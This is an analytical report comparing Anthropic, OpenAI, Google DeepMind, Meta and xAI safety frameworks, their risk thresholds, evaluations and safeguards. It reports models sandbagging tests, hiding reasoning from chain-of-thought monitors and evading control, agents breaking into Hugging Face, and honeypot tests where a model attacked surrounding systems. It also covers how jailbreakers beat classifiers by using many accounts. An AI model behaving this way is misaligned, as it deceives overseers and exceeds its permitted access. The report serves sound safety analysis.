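OpenAI does have an earlier threshold for self-improvement, called High. A model reaches it if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. This threshold measures researchers' productivity, which Anthropic decided not to use for its own threshold. It is lower and should give an earlier warning.

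The Critical level requires either an AI agent that outperforms human research scientists or a pace of progress at which OpenAI produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, sustained for several months. OpenAI gives the step from its o1 model to o3 as an example of a generation, and four weeks as an example of the shortened time.

OpenAI's acceleration threshold is therefore five times the old speed, while Anthropic's is twice. The gap is larger than it sounds because progress compounds. If an ordinary year brings a 9-fold increase, a year at double speed brings 81-fold and a year at five times the speed brings about 59,000-fold. However, the two baselines differ. OpenAI always compares with 2024, so ordinary acceleration since then counts towards its threshold, while Anthropic compares with the rate it would expect without significant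 AI help.

Google DeepMind sets more than one critical level for AI research. It is concerned that AI capable of such research could reduce society's ability to manage AI risks, whether from misuse, misaligned models or wider disruption.

### Loss of control and misalignment

A misaligned model pursues goals that its developer did not intend. The companies' thresholds for misalignment differ more than their thresholds for weapons risks, partly because the danger from misalignment depends on what a model tends to do and what people allow it to do, as well as what it can do.

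Anthropic's sabotage threshold applies to AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have a moderate ability to pursue goals independently and conceal what they are doing. Together, these traits must make it plausible that the systems could carry out sabotage that permanently and substantially raises the odds of a later global catastrophe.

Anthropic expects this to matter first inside large AI companies, where a model might interfere with the training of its successors or with the evidence about their safety. Later it could matter in governments. Because the definition includes reliance and access, a company could cross the threshold by giving an existing model more responsibility, without building a new one, or stay below it by keeping a capable model away from sensitive work.

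In its legal document, OpenAI sets three tiers based on how independently a model can work and how well it can deceive:

- At the first, the model reliably completes complex tasks with many steps but falls short of human experts, and deceives people only in narrow situations when heavily prompted to.
- At the second, it matches an expert on long, complex tasks and can reliably avoid detection, even when people monitor its written reasoning.
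- At the third, it outperforms the best experts on most complex projects, works alone for long periods, and is so stealthy that monitoring cannot reliably detect or rule out that it has evaded human control.

The upper tiers are hard to test for because a model that is good at hiding its behaviour may also hide it from evaluators. The third tier partly allows for this, since OpenAI can apply it once monitoring can no longer rule out that a model has escaped control, without proof that it has. But OpenAI calls these tiers exploratory, except where they concern self-improvement, and warns that they may change substantially. The Preparedness Framework keeps deception and long-range autonomy in its research categories.

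*Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* notes that the company merged misalignment and AI research into one area in April 2026. That area has a tracked level for stealth and situational awareness, which broadly means a model's ability to hide what it is doing and to understand its own circumstances, but its critical levels are all for AI research. Google DeepMind therefore treats a model's ability to deceive as a significant risk, and reserves the severe category for models that can also speed up AI development.

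### Manipulation

When OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion in April 2025, it said that the risks did not fit its criteria and that many of them needed solutions across society. It said it would address them through its rules against political manipulation and its investigations of influence campaigns. It did not say which criterion persuasion failed, but the last one, that the harm be immediate or irremediable, is a likely candidate because propaganda usually works gradually and people can respond to it.

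In OpenAI's legal document, manipulation includes election interference and other coordinated campaigns to sway public opinion. But manipulation is the only category in the document without tiers, so no level of persuasive ability triggers anything.

Google DeepMind made the opposite choice. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) quotes its September 2025 definition, which covers models that people could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors in identified high stakes contexts". The company told Axios that it had developed tests for this, including studies with human participants.

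Those studies weaken the argument that manipulation is too poorly understood to set a threshold for, but they don't fully rebut OpenAI's case for monitoring after release. A study can measure how much a model changes participants' minds, but the damage from an influence campaign also depends on how many people it reaches and who runs it. Google DeepMind's wording also doesn't specify which contexts count as high-stakes.

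Anthropic's voluntary policy has no threshold for manipulation. When Anthropic announced its compliance framework in December 2025, it did not list manipulation among the risks covered, but it had added it by July 2026. The EU Code is a more likely reason for the change than the state laws, which don't cover manipulation.

### Meta and xAI

Meta defines its thresholds by outcome, starting from catastrophic scenarios and assessing how far a model would "uniquely enable" someone to carry them out. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) describes three levels. A model is moderate if it gives no significant help with a scenario, and Meta can release it. It is high if it gives significant help but not enough to uniquely enable the scenario, and Meta does not release it. At the critical level, Meta stops development.

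This approach usefully makes Meta think about the whole route to a disaster instead of a test score, but the word "uniquely" is a problem. If two companies had equally capable models, each could argue that its own model did not uniquely enable anything because the other's would do just as well. OpenAI avoids this problem by comparing its models with the tools of 2021.

In 2025, xAI said only that it "may utilize" its thresholds, so even an exact numerical limit would have committed it to little. Both companies' 2025 definitions may be out of date.

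### Whether outsiders can check a threshold without numbers

Critics object that a threshold described only in words lets a company decide for itself whether a model has crossed it. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave every developer a score below 25 percent for defining its risk tolerance, the amount of risk it is prepared to accept. Thresholds often depended on words such as "severe" or "acceptable", with no measurable condition to define them. The Future of Life Institute also notes that Google DeepMind attributes its critical levels to "ongoing analysis" but does not include the details in its framework.

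The developers reply that the science does not yet support anything more exact. Google DeepMind accepts that its assessments will often involve subjective analysis because methods of assessing AI risk are still developing. Anthropic argues that tests fixed in advance can miss new dangers or be too cautious about capabilities that turn out to be less dangerous than expected. It hopes to make its recommendations more specific over time.

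The first version of Anthropic's policy set a sixfold safety margin, which looked rigorous even though Anthropic didn't know how to measure it. Anthropic later admitted that its techniques could not predict the margin with confidence and that it had relied on rough predictions.

However, developers already use numbers internally. Before testing a model, OpenAI sets scores on automated tests that would indicate the model may have reached a threshold. It treats these scores as warnings and also considers other evidence, because a high score does not prove that a model is dangerous. That justifies not relying on scores alone, but it doesn't justify leaving them out of the threshold definitions. If they were included, outsiders could compare them with the results in a system card and ask why OpenAI had overridden a warning. OpenAI calls its cyber tiers "measurable thresholds", but the published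 descriptions contain no measurements.

#### What a number would add

The August 2025 version of METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* illustrates a numerical threshold. One tier covers models that could carry out damaging cyberattacks on their own for no more than it would cost to hire human experts. The threshold for this tier is a 50% success rate, with thorough elicitation, on hacking challenges that would take a typical human expert eight hours.

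This has advantages. Two laboratories could run the same challenges and compare their results. If a model succeeded 70 percent of the time, its developer could hardly claim the model was below the threshold. People could also follow the scores of successive models and estimate when one would cross the threshold.

The number is a less reliable measure of a model's ability than it seems. Suppose the test has 100 challenges and a model can really solve half of such problems. By luck alone, it could easily score anywhere from 40 to 60. A developer might also choose challenges that suit the result it wants, or make less effort to draw out the model's full ability. Unlike solving set challenges, breaking into a defended company requires the model to find its own target and avoid being noticed. METR offers the tier only as an example and cautions that its descriptions do not always explain how to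 measure each level.

Anthropic's AI research threshold uses numbers, but it is as hard to check as one stated in words. It includes a factor of five and a doubling of "aggregate capabilities", but no named index for measuring the doubling. Anthropic also has to judge what progress would have been without AI and whether automation plausibly caused the change. An outsider would need the company's internal records to challenge those judgments.

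By contrast, OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity has no numbers, but it describes something people could observe: a model using previously unknown flaws to break into many well-defended systems without human help. This gave critics a specific standard to argue over after the Hugging Face break-in, but they could not prove that OpenAI had passed it, partly because OpenAI had not defined "many" or said how well defended the systems had to be.

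The objection is therefore strongest against terms like "acceptable risk", which no event could contradict, and weaker against thresholds that describe a particular act. Developers could make these thresholds easier to check, without waiting for better science, by publishing examples of results that would count as crossing them. OpenAI has begun to do this. Its tiers for cyberattack, weapons and loss of control each come with examples of what a model at that level could do.

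### Who covers what

The table covers Anthropic's voluntary policy, OpenAI's two documents and Google DeepMind's framework. It omits Anthropic's compliance framework, which also covers cyberattacks, nuclear and radiological weapons, and manipulation. It also omits Meta and xAI because a comparison based on their 2025 definitions could mislead readers.

| Risk | Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework |
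|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Two thresholds in words: known weapons and new ones | High and Critical, in words | Tiers 2 and 3 match High and Critical | Tracked and critical levels |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | No threshold | Research category, no levels | In scope, but the upper tiers don't describe them | In the same area as chemical and biological weapons |
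| Cyberattack | No threshold | High and Critical, in words | Three tiers; the upper two closely follow High and Critical | Critical level only |
| Automated AI research | One threshold with two numbers: up to 5 times the cost of staff, or twice the rate of progress | High in words; Critical includes a number: one-fifth of the time taken in 2024 | Part of loss of control | Critical levels |
| Loss of control or misalignment | One threshold in words, based on ability, access and reliance | Research categories, no levels | Three tiers in words, mostly exploratory | Tracked level for stealth and situational awareness |
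| Manipulation | No threshold | Dropped in April 2025 | In scope, no tiers | Critical level, in words |

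## How a developer decides that a threshold has been reached

Most thresholds are descriptions in words, so developers have to judge whether a particular model fits them. They start with test results and then add expert opinion. For the most capable models, they often can no longer rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but can't show that it has.

### From threat model to judgement

In its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI begins with a threat model, an account of who might cause severe harm with an AI model and how. For biological weapons, it divides the attacker's work into five stages: ideation, acquisition, magnification (producing more of the agent), formulation and release.

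Nobody can safely test whether a model would help a real attacker succeed, so OpenAI tests it on safer tasks that require similar abilities. Its automated biology tests cover the sensitive information an attacker would need at each stage, including how to troubleshoot laboratory work. OpenAI also checks whether the model can use relevant tools, for example to order precursor materials online. It then compares the results with warning scores it set in advance.

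The next step is elicitation, in which OpenAI tries to get as much out of the model as the attacker in the threat model could. Testers use the most capable settings, the best available scaffolds (software that lets a model plan and act over many steps), and a version of the model that almost never refuses. If OpenAI plans to release the weights, testers should also try training the model further, because attackers could do the same.

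When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it did not rerun its safety evaluations on the strongest version, "pro", which uses extra computing power to work on a problem in parallel. It judged that the results for the standard reasoning version were a good enough guide.

If the automated results leave doubt, OpenAI can order "deep dives", in which experts may try to get dangerous help from the model or an outside group may run a study in a real laboratory. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, then weighs all the evidence, including how reliable the tests were. The committee can conclude that the model has crossed the threshold, that it has not, or that more research is needed.

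If no automated score reaches the warning level, the committee may conclude that the model is below the threshold without ordering a deep dive. This is a weakness because a poor automated test could lead the committee to skip the research that would have exposed the test's flaws.

Anthropic's experts write a Risk Report that describes the threat models, the evidence about each AI model's abilities and behaviour, and the safeguards in place. They then argue whether the model has crossed a threshold and how much risk remains. Because its policy has no fixed set of tests, Anthropic can replace a test that has stopped being useful, but one report is harder to compare with the next.

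### What a test result can prove

OpenAI accepts in its Frontier Governance Framework that some tests can help show that a model has not reached a threshold, but that passing them does not establish that it has. A model that can't answer basic questions about growing a pathogen, even with good elicitation, almost certainly can't guide a novice through making a weapon. But the novice also needs manual skill, equipment and materials, so even a model that answers every question correctly might be of little use.

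A low score may understate a model's abilities, because users may later find better ways to draw them out. OpenAI therefore treats a measured result as a lower bound. A score of 20 percent, for example, means that the model can solve at least 20 percent of the problems, and perhaps many more with better tools.

Repeated attempts alone can greatly increase a model's chance of solving a problem. Suppose a model has a 20 percent chance of solving a particular problem on each attempt. If the attempts are independent, its chance of solving the problem at least once in ten attempts is 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89 percent. Testers who give the model a single attempt would seriously underestimate its usefulness to an attacker who can try many times and recognise a correct answer.

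Ruling out a capability is harder than OpenAI's account of its tests suggests, because a test shows only the least a model can do. The developer also has to argue that even a determined attacker would not get much better results from the model. That is easy if the model scores 5 percent on a test where 60 percent would be worrying, and much harder if it scores 50 percent.

As models improve, they get nearly every question on a test right, and the developer can no longer use that test to rule out that a model has crossed the threshold. The developer then has to find a harder test, pay for a slower study with human participants, or assume that the model has crossed the threshold.

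### When each developer tests, and how much margin it leaves

OpenAI's main checkpoint is before deployment. Every model covered by the Preparedness Framework must go through the automated tests, including:

- every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release;
- any AI agent that substantially advances what such systems can do, even if OpenAI will use it only internally;
- an existing model whose conditions of use change significantly, for example because OpenAI lets customers train it further;
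- a minor update that turns out to be much more capable than expected.

OpenAI can also test a model partway through development if it forecasts that the model could pose a severe risk before release.

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months rather than with each release. The report covers all its publicly deployed models and the riskiest internal ones. If Anthropic releases a model significantly more capable than those it has publicly analysed, it must publish a separate analysis.

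Anthropic has 30 days to publish an analysis after it determines that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than those it has already analysed. Its policy sets no deadline for that determination, so staff could be using the model for some time before the 30 days begin. OpenAI's rule for new internal agents is stricter because it requires testing before deployment.

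A safety margin is meant to cover what happens between tests. Anthropic's original margin was supposed to ensure that a model stayed below a threshold even if the company scaled it up sixfold before testing again. Anthropic's example of ordinary progress was ninefold growth per year, and at that rate a sixfold increase takes about ten months. Anthropic's current policy has no numerical margin.

OpenAI does not give a number either. Its Frontier Governance Framework promises "appropriate safety margins". Its one example is that OpenAI has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. The size of the margin therefore depends on how much evidence OpenAI requires to rule out a capability.

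Google DeepMind sets an alert threshold below each critical level to give itself time to prepare. In 2025 it reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed the alert threshold for cyberattack without reaching the critical level. It thought a revised model might reach that level within months, so it sped up its work on safeguards. An alert threshold is more useful than a simple pass or fail, provided the developer tests often enough to notice that a model has passed it before the model reaches the critical level.

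### What the Code of Practice asks of evaluations

The EU's Code of Practice is more specific about the conditions evaluators should work under. According to METR, a signatory should give them the following, as appropriate for assessing systemic risk:

- access to the model, which may include its internal activity, the scores behind its choice of each next word, its written reasoning, and a version with few safeguards;
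- information, which may include its standing instructions, its training data and earlier test results;
- enough time before release, with a recommended minimum of twenty business days;
- enough computing power, staff and engineering support.

If evaluators have only the public product and it refuses to answer, they can't tell whether the model lacks the knowledge or its safeguards are blocking the answer. They can find out by testing a version with few safeguards. But such a version is dangerous if it leaks, so the Code calls for this level of access only where it is compatible with the model's security.

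A signatory should also bring in independent outside evaluators for each new frontier model, and at least every six months after that for its most capable models. The same standards apply to the evaluators' work. OpenAI promises less in its Preparedness Framework. The company will have third parties evaluate a model's capabilities if it decides that deeper testing is needed and if such testing is "available and feasible".

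Twenty business days is a long time at the current pace of releases. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it would work with government agencies and AI safety organisations to test Astra, and it released the model on 3 September. An evaluator who got access on Monday 10 August would have had 18 business days before the release. Some evaluators may have started earlier, and twenty days is only a recommendation, but the schedule left little time to deal with a surprising result.

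The Code exempts a new model from outside evaluation if it is "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed. This avoids repeating expensive work for every small update. But if the evaluators missed a dangerous ability in the earlier model, it is possible that nobody outside the company will look for it in the next one.

### Precautionary determinations

OpenAI made its first precautionary determination for a release in July 2025, when it treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology. ChatGPT agent could browse the web and carry out tasks. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it applied the safeguards as a precaution. In February 2026 it also treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity without definitive evidence.

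The case for precaution is that OpenAI could do much more harm by wrongly treating a model as safe than by wrongly treating it as High. The first mistake could help someone make a weapon, while the second gives some biologists and security researchers unnecessary refusals. Precaution also lets a company prepare its safeguards without waiting for a laboratory study that might take months.

Outsiders learn less from a precautionary label than from a firm finding, because they can't tell whether the company narrowly failed to rule out that the model had reached the threshold or the model is well past it. The company may also feel freer to argue about which safeguards the label requires, as OpenAI did in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex.

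#### Astra

Precaution is much more disruptive at the Critical level because it also slows development. OpenAI first faced this disruption with Astra. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, said the company had concluded the night before, from expert assessments and several days of internal tests, that it could not rule out Critical capability in cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported the same day that OpenAI slowed development while it put safeguards in place, although it had not yet established that Astra was Critical.

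On 1 September, OpenAI published the evidence it had used to decide whether Astra had reached the Critical level. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known vulnerabilities into working attacks. The score was weak evidence because the Critical level concerns vulnerabilities that nobody knows about yet, and because Astra might have seen the test's answers in its training data.

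To deal with the second problem, OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed vulnerabilities in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra took control of the software far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's earlier model, and wrote much less text to do it. It also found and used two previously unknown vulnerabilities.

The most direct evidence came from experts who tested Astra against a well-defended browser and operating system. Astra found unknown flaws in the browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a web file. It also found several flaws in the operating system and used them to give an ordinary user account full control.

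These results are much stronger evidence than a quiz score, because Astra did a large part of what the threshold describes. OpenAI still had to make a judgement, because the threshold requires exploits of every severity in "many" well-defended critical systems, and the announcement describes expert tests on only one browser and one operating system. OpenAI inferred that Astra could do the same elsewhere. This is reasonable, since browsers and operating systems are among the best-defended software in common use, but another company could have read the same evidence and concluded only that it "cannot rule out" Astra reaching the threshold.

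After 25 days of uncertainty, OpenAI firmly concluded that the model was Critical, which confirmed that tightening its controls in August as a precaution had been justified. If OpenAI had waited for proof, staff would have spent those weeks working with a Critical model under weaker protection.

### How Anthropic judged its Claude models

Anthropic's hardest published decision about AI research came in February 2026, when it found that Claude Opus 4.6 fell short of the old threshold for automating entry-level research. Anthropic admitted that the finding was uncomfortably subjective.

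Anthropic published a Sabotage Risk Report on the model anyway. It had promised one for every later frontier model that clearly exceeded Opus 4.5, so it would not have to rely only on its judgement about the threshold. This was a sensible response to an uncertain result, because it reduced the harm a wrong judgement could do.

Keeping Opus 4.5 at the existing safety level was already "a non-trivial decision", according to thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.5*. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi agreed that Anthropic had been right to release the next model under the same protections, but argued that the company's process was "breaking down" and was not on track to reliably reach the right answer for Opus 5.

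When Opus 5 came out in July, Anthropic could avoid much of the problem by comparing it with a model it had already assessed. The company reasoned in its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 that the model was not more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which it had judged to pose very low alignment risk, and that Opus 5 showed no worrying new alignment properties. Anthropic had likewise concluded in its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 that the model did not advance the frontier beyond the company's most capable model.

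Comparing models saves time and is often more reliable than measuring a model's danger from scratch. But a model can be weaker overall and still be better at one dangerous task. Comparison also helps less with the strongest models, because a weaker predecessor's clean record is little evidence of what they can newly do. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, says that the model advances the frontier in areas including coding and scientific reasoning.

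#### Chemical and biological weapons

Anthropic has been more willing to say that its models have crossed the lower of its two weapons thresholds, which covers help with known weapons. *Section 2*, hugobowne's summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that Anthropic thought the model had probably crossed it. The model could give specific, practical information that might save even experts time. It also scored so highly on many tests that they no longer helped Anthropic measure the danger, and the company relied partly on judgement to conclude that catastrophic risk remained low.

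The higher threshold covers new weapons, and Anthropic has not said that any of these models crossed it. In its June system card for Mythos 5, Anthropic (2026) found that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but judged that it was still below the higher threshold. That threshold requires a model to replace a world-leading specialist, and a model can speed up a team's work without doing that. In September, Anthropic likewise judged that Claude Opus 5.5 had crossed the lower threshold but not the higher one.

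Anthropic's verdict depends heavily on the wording of the threshold, which it revised on 26 May, two weeks before it published the Mythos 5 card. A reader would need the verdict under both the old and new wording to know how close the model came to the threshold.

### Models that recognise tests

All this evidence is less reliable if a model can detect when it is being tested. A model might deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous ability, which researchers call sandbagging. If OpenAI finds sandbagging, its Preparedness Framework calls for either an elicitation method that overcomes it or a cautious upper estimate of the model's full ability.

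Both remedies require the developer to notice the problem. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported that Astra could underperform in tests without OpenAI's monitors detecting it. Astra was also better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling its chain of thought, the written reasoning that the monitors read, and less likely to reveal incriminating information there. These findings came largely from experiments in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring, so they are evidence that Astra can hide its abilities, but not that it does so without being told to.

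A model can sandbag a test, for example by pretending to be unable to break into a browser. This makes it risky to trust low scores, such as those a developer uses to argue that a model is still below a threshold. Sandbagging doesn't cast doubt on Astra's Critical designation, because a model can't fake a working attack.

Tests of behaviour have a related problem, because a model may follow the rules only when it thinks someone is watching. OpenAI built "honeypot" tests using the hardest tasks from the evaluation that its agents were running when they broke into Hugging Face. Each gave the model a chance to attack the surrounding computer systems instead of solving its task. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted an attack in 56 percent of tests that simulated the original conditions, without the safeguards used in the public product, while Astra never attempted one.

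Astra may have learned to respect the limits, or it may have recognised that it was being tested. On 9 September, six days after publishing the system card, OpenAI revised it to warn that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings. OpenAI also advised readers to consider the results alongside its findings on the model's awareness of tests.

OpenAI looks for that awareness partly by reading the chain of thought for passages where the model considers how people will grade or monitor it. This method can only detect awareness that the model writes down. The Opus 4.6 system card, which thezvi quotes, describes a model that could tell tests from real use without saying so. A drop in written mentions could therefore mean that a model notices tests less often or just that it mentions them less.

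More realistic tests should help, because a model has fewer clues that it is being tested when its tasks come from ordinary work. OpenAI also ran Astra through a simulation based on more than 54,000 coding tasks from its own staff's work. Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. A simulation can still differ from real use in ways that the model detects.

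Anthropic expects the problem to get worse as models take over more of the research at AI companies. By the time a model crosses the automated research threshold, AI systems may be doing much of the analysis behind the company's risk assessments. Anthropic's policy recommends that developers then consider whether the models have manipulated the evidence about their own safety.

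## The safeguards and security that a threshold triggers

Once a developer decides that a model has crossed a threshold, or can't rule it out, it has to guard against customers who misuse the model, thieves who copy its weights, and harmful actions by the model while staff use it. Not every threshold triggers all three kinds of protection. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lists all three for a model that is High in cybersecurity, only protection against misuse and theft for one that is High in biology, and only security controls for one that is High in self-improvement.

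### Protection against misuse by customers

Anthropic calls its current package of protections ASL-3, after the third safety level in its original policy. The package applies to models that could help novices make known chemical or biological weapons. In October 2024, Anthropic published non-binding plans for its defences against misuse, which had four layers:

- Access rules let Anthropic adjust the safeguards for vetted partners, after considering how trustworthy each partner is and how beneficial its work would be.
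- Classifiers scan each request and score the answer while the model is still writing it, so the system can step in before the answer is complete.
- Slower checks examine exchanges more thoroughly afterwards.
- Staff respond quickly to new jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model past its safeguards, and retrain the classifiers to catch them.

The current policy sets a minimum standard for one of these layers. Anthropic says its classifiers will be at least as robust as the first ones it used, called Constitutional Classifiers.

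Anthropic also pays outsiders to find jailbreaks through a bug bounty programme. In February 2026 it set a goal of building an internal method that would find at least as much as the programme's hundreds of participants combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it met the goal on 6 October, almost three months early. It had compared an automated system with bounties run against its biological weapons classifiers between April and September. Better testing helps Anthropic find weaknesses before attackers do, but outsiders can't learn from it how many weaknesses the classifiers still have.

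If a model crossed the higher threshold, which covers new weapons, Anthropic would apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to a wider range of uses. It would also identify the most worrying routes to such weapons and advise policymakers on how to detect them. Anthropic recommends that the industry's safeguards be strong enough that even well-funded, well-staffed attackers would be unlikely to get past them reliably, but it does not promise to make its own protections harder to break.

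#### OpenAI's three claims

OpenAI has to support at least one of three claims for every plausible way that a customer could use a model to cause severe harm:

- Users can't get the dangerous help, because the model refuses and resists jailbreaks.
- Monitors will stop users before they do an unacceptable amount of harm.
- The people who have access won't misuse it.

OpenAI chooses a measure of how well each safeguard works and sets a pass mark. It might measure how quickly it fixes a known jailbreak, or whether testers can open a certain number of accounts without being noticed.

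The protection a classifier provides depends heavily on how many accounts a user can open. Suppose a classifier blocks 99 percent of dangerous requests and the company bans a user after five blocked requests. If the attempts are independent, a user with one account has about a 5 percent chance of getting an answer. With 20 accounts, the user gets 100 attempts and about a 63 percent chance. Identity checks that keep banned users out can therefore be as valuable as a better classifier.

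OpenAI describes its lists of safeguards as illustrative, so it doesn't promise to use any particular one. The other companies use similar methods. Google DeepMind trains models to refuse harmful requests and monitors users. In their 2025 frameworks, Meta and xAI also listed filters for dangerous requests, and Meta added staged releases, in which a model reaches a few users before everyone else.

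#### When anyone can download the model

Most of these measures work only while the model runs on computers that the developer controls. Meta has released the weights of many of its Llama models, which lets people run them on their own machines. These users can leave out the classifiers, and Meta can't monitor what they ask, ban them or fix a jailbreak in copies they already have. Refusals are part of the model, so downloaded copies keep them, but a user with some technical skill can train them away.

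The main safeguard for an open model is therefore the decision whether to release it. Under its 2025 framework, Meta keeps any model it rates "high" risk within a core research group until it has reduced the risk to "moderate".

Mistakes in testing are more serious for an open model because Meta can't undo the release. If somebody found a dangerous ability in a Claude model a year after its release, Anthropic could update its classifiers or withdraw the model. Meta could withdraw its own copy but not the ones that people had downloaded.

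### Protection of model weights against theft

A thief who copies a model's weights can do anything that a user of an open model can do, but the developer never judged the model safe to give away. In 2024 the research organisation RAND proposed five security levels for model weights. Each level names the strongest kind of attack that a company should be able to stop:

1. attempts by amateurs;
2. opportunistic attacks by professionals;
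3. attacks by criminal groups and insiders;
4. ordinary operations by the most capable state hackers;
5. operations that those hackers treat as a top priority.

The table shows each developer's security goals. The entries for Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI come from their 2025 frameworks, so they may be out of date.

| Developer | Security level or standard | Threshold it applies to | Whether the framework claims it is met |
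|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Roughly RAND level 4, as a recommendation to the industry | New chemical and biological weapons; automated AI research | No |
| OpenAI | No RAND level; practices aligned with general standards such as ISO 27001 and SOC 2 | High in any tracked category | Yes, for ISO 27001 certification and SOC 2 audits |
| Google DeepMind | RAND levels 2 to 4, as recommendations | Level 2 for weapons and cyberattack; levels 3 and 4 for AI research | No |
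| Meta | No RAND level; protection against hacking and theft | High and critical | No |
| xAI | No RAND level; protection against a motivated attacker who does not work for a state | Not tied to one threshold | Yes |

#### Anthropic and level 4

Anthropic planned a set of ambitious research projects on security against the world's best-resourced attackers and had launched them by April 2026. It does not promise to reach level 4 on its own.

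Even level 4 security may not meet Anthropic's recommendation. Once models can automate AI research, Anthropic wants developers to show that weight theft would not make anyone, including teams backed by leading states, significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Level 4 protects against only those states' ordinary operations, so a developer would need level 5 if one of them made stealing the weights a top priority. Anthropic makes the required level depend on the strongest plausible attackers who are not bound by credible safety rules of their own.

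The security part of ASL-3 is much less demanding. Until 14 May 2025, the only insiders it explicitly excluded from the attackers it must stop were highly sophisticated, state-compromised ones. That day, eight days before first activating these protections, Anthropic widened the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. It reasoned that the weapons danger comes from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that jailbreaks are more likely than theft to cause this. But an employee who stole the weights could post them online, giving everyone an unguarded model at once.

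Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since written in an essay from 30 November that the company delayed training because the next generation of models would require "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time" (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic has set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Readers can't tell from that number how many flaws remain or what kind of attacker could still get in.

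#### OpenAI and general security standards

ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security, and SOC 2 is a type of audit for companies that handle customers' data. Both are well established, so independent auditors know how to check them, but many ordinary companies hold the same certificates. A certificate is evidence that OpenAI has suitable controls and follows them, but it isn't evidence of which attackers those controls would stop.

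OpenAI describes some of the controls in its Frontier Governance Framework. The company says it encrypts the weights, keeps detailed logs of who uses them, and can require several people to approve access. It also says it screens staff and watches for unusual activity, which could help against insiders.

OpenAI strengthened its protection of Astra before establishing whether the model was Critical. In August 2026, Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* reported that OpenAI had introduced isolated testing environments, restricted network and tool access, and better protection and encryption of model weights. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* adds that many research tasks involving Astra remained paused until they could meet a tougher security standard.

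Outsiders can't check these measures against the Preparedness Framework, because the framework has no security standard for Critical models. OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical. In August 2026 it said it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. It confirmed the classification in *Path to Astra* on 1 September, while it was still rewriting the framework.

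#### What the EU and California require

Under the EU's Code of Practice, a signatory must set a security goal naming the attackers its protections are meant to stop. The goal must cover at least insiders, outside attackers who don't work for a state, and any other attackers the company expects. This minimum is close to RAND's level 3, though a company that expects attacks by state hackers must plan for them too. The Code exempts a model from these security rules if anyone can already download a more capable one, since a thief would gain little from stealing the weaker model.

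Anthropic's exclusion of sophisticated insiders from ASL-3 is somewhat at odds with the Code, which it has signed. It may have set a broader security goal in the documents it gives the AI Office, but the public can't tell.

California sets no minimum. A large developer only has to describe how it secures unreleased weights, and then do what it described.

### Protection against the model's own actions inside the company

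Misuse safeguards in a public product may do little to protect the company, because employees often use less restricted versions of the model and give them access to code and internal systems. The frameworks differ on what must be in place before this internal use begins.

| Framework | Safeguards required before or during internal use |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use of a model that is High in cybersecurity; safeguards during development for any Critical model |
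| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Covers internal use "in some cases", where a model might get around oversight |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | No particular safeguards before use begins; for automated AI research, Anthropic plans to log and analyse all critical AI development |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework | Safeguards for high-risk internal uses of models that could speed up AI research or undermine human control |
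| Meta, Frontier AI Framework (2025) | Access only for a core research group at the high level, and for a few experts at the critical level |

OpenAI's cybersecurity rule is the most specific, but it doesn't define "large-scale". A hundred engineers could therefore use a model rated High for weeks before OpenAI decided that the rule applied.

For a model covered by the rule, OpenAI has to argue that the model could not cause severe harm on its own. It can argue that the model lacks the ability to act alone, reliably applies human values, or reliably follows instructions that rule out the harm. It can also argue that people and monitoring systems would stop the model in time, or that the model has no access to the tools it would need. OpenAI based its defence in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex on the model's inability to act alone, an argument that becomes harder to make as models improve.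 The arguments about values and instructions are hard to prove if a model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Restricting the model's access to tools is easier to verify but makes the model less useful to staff.

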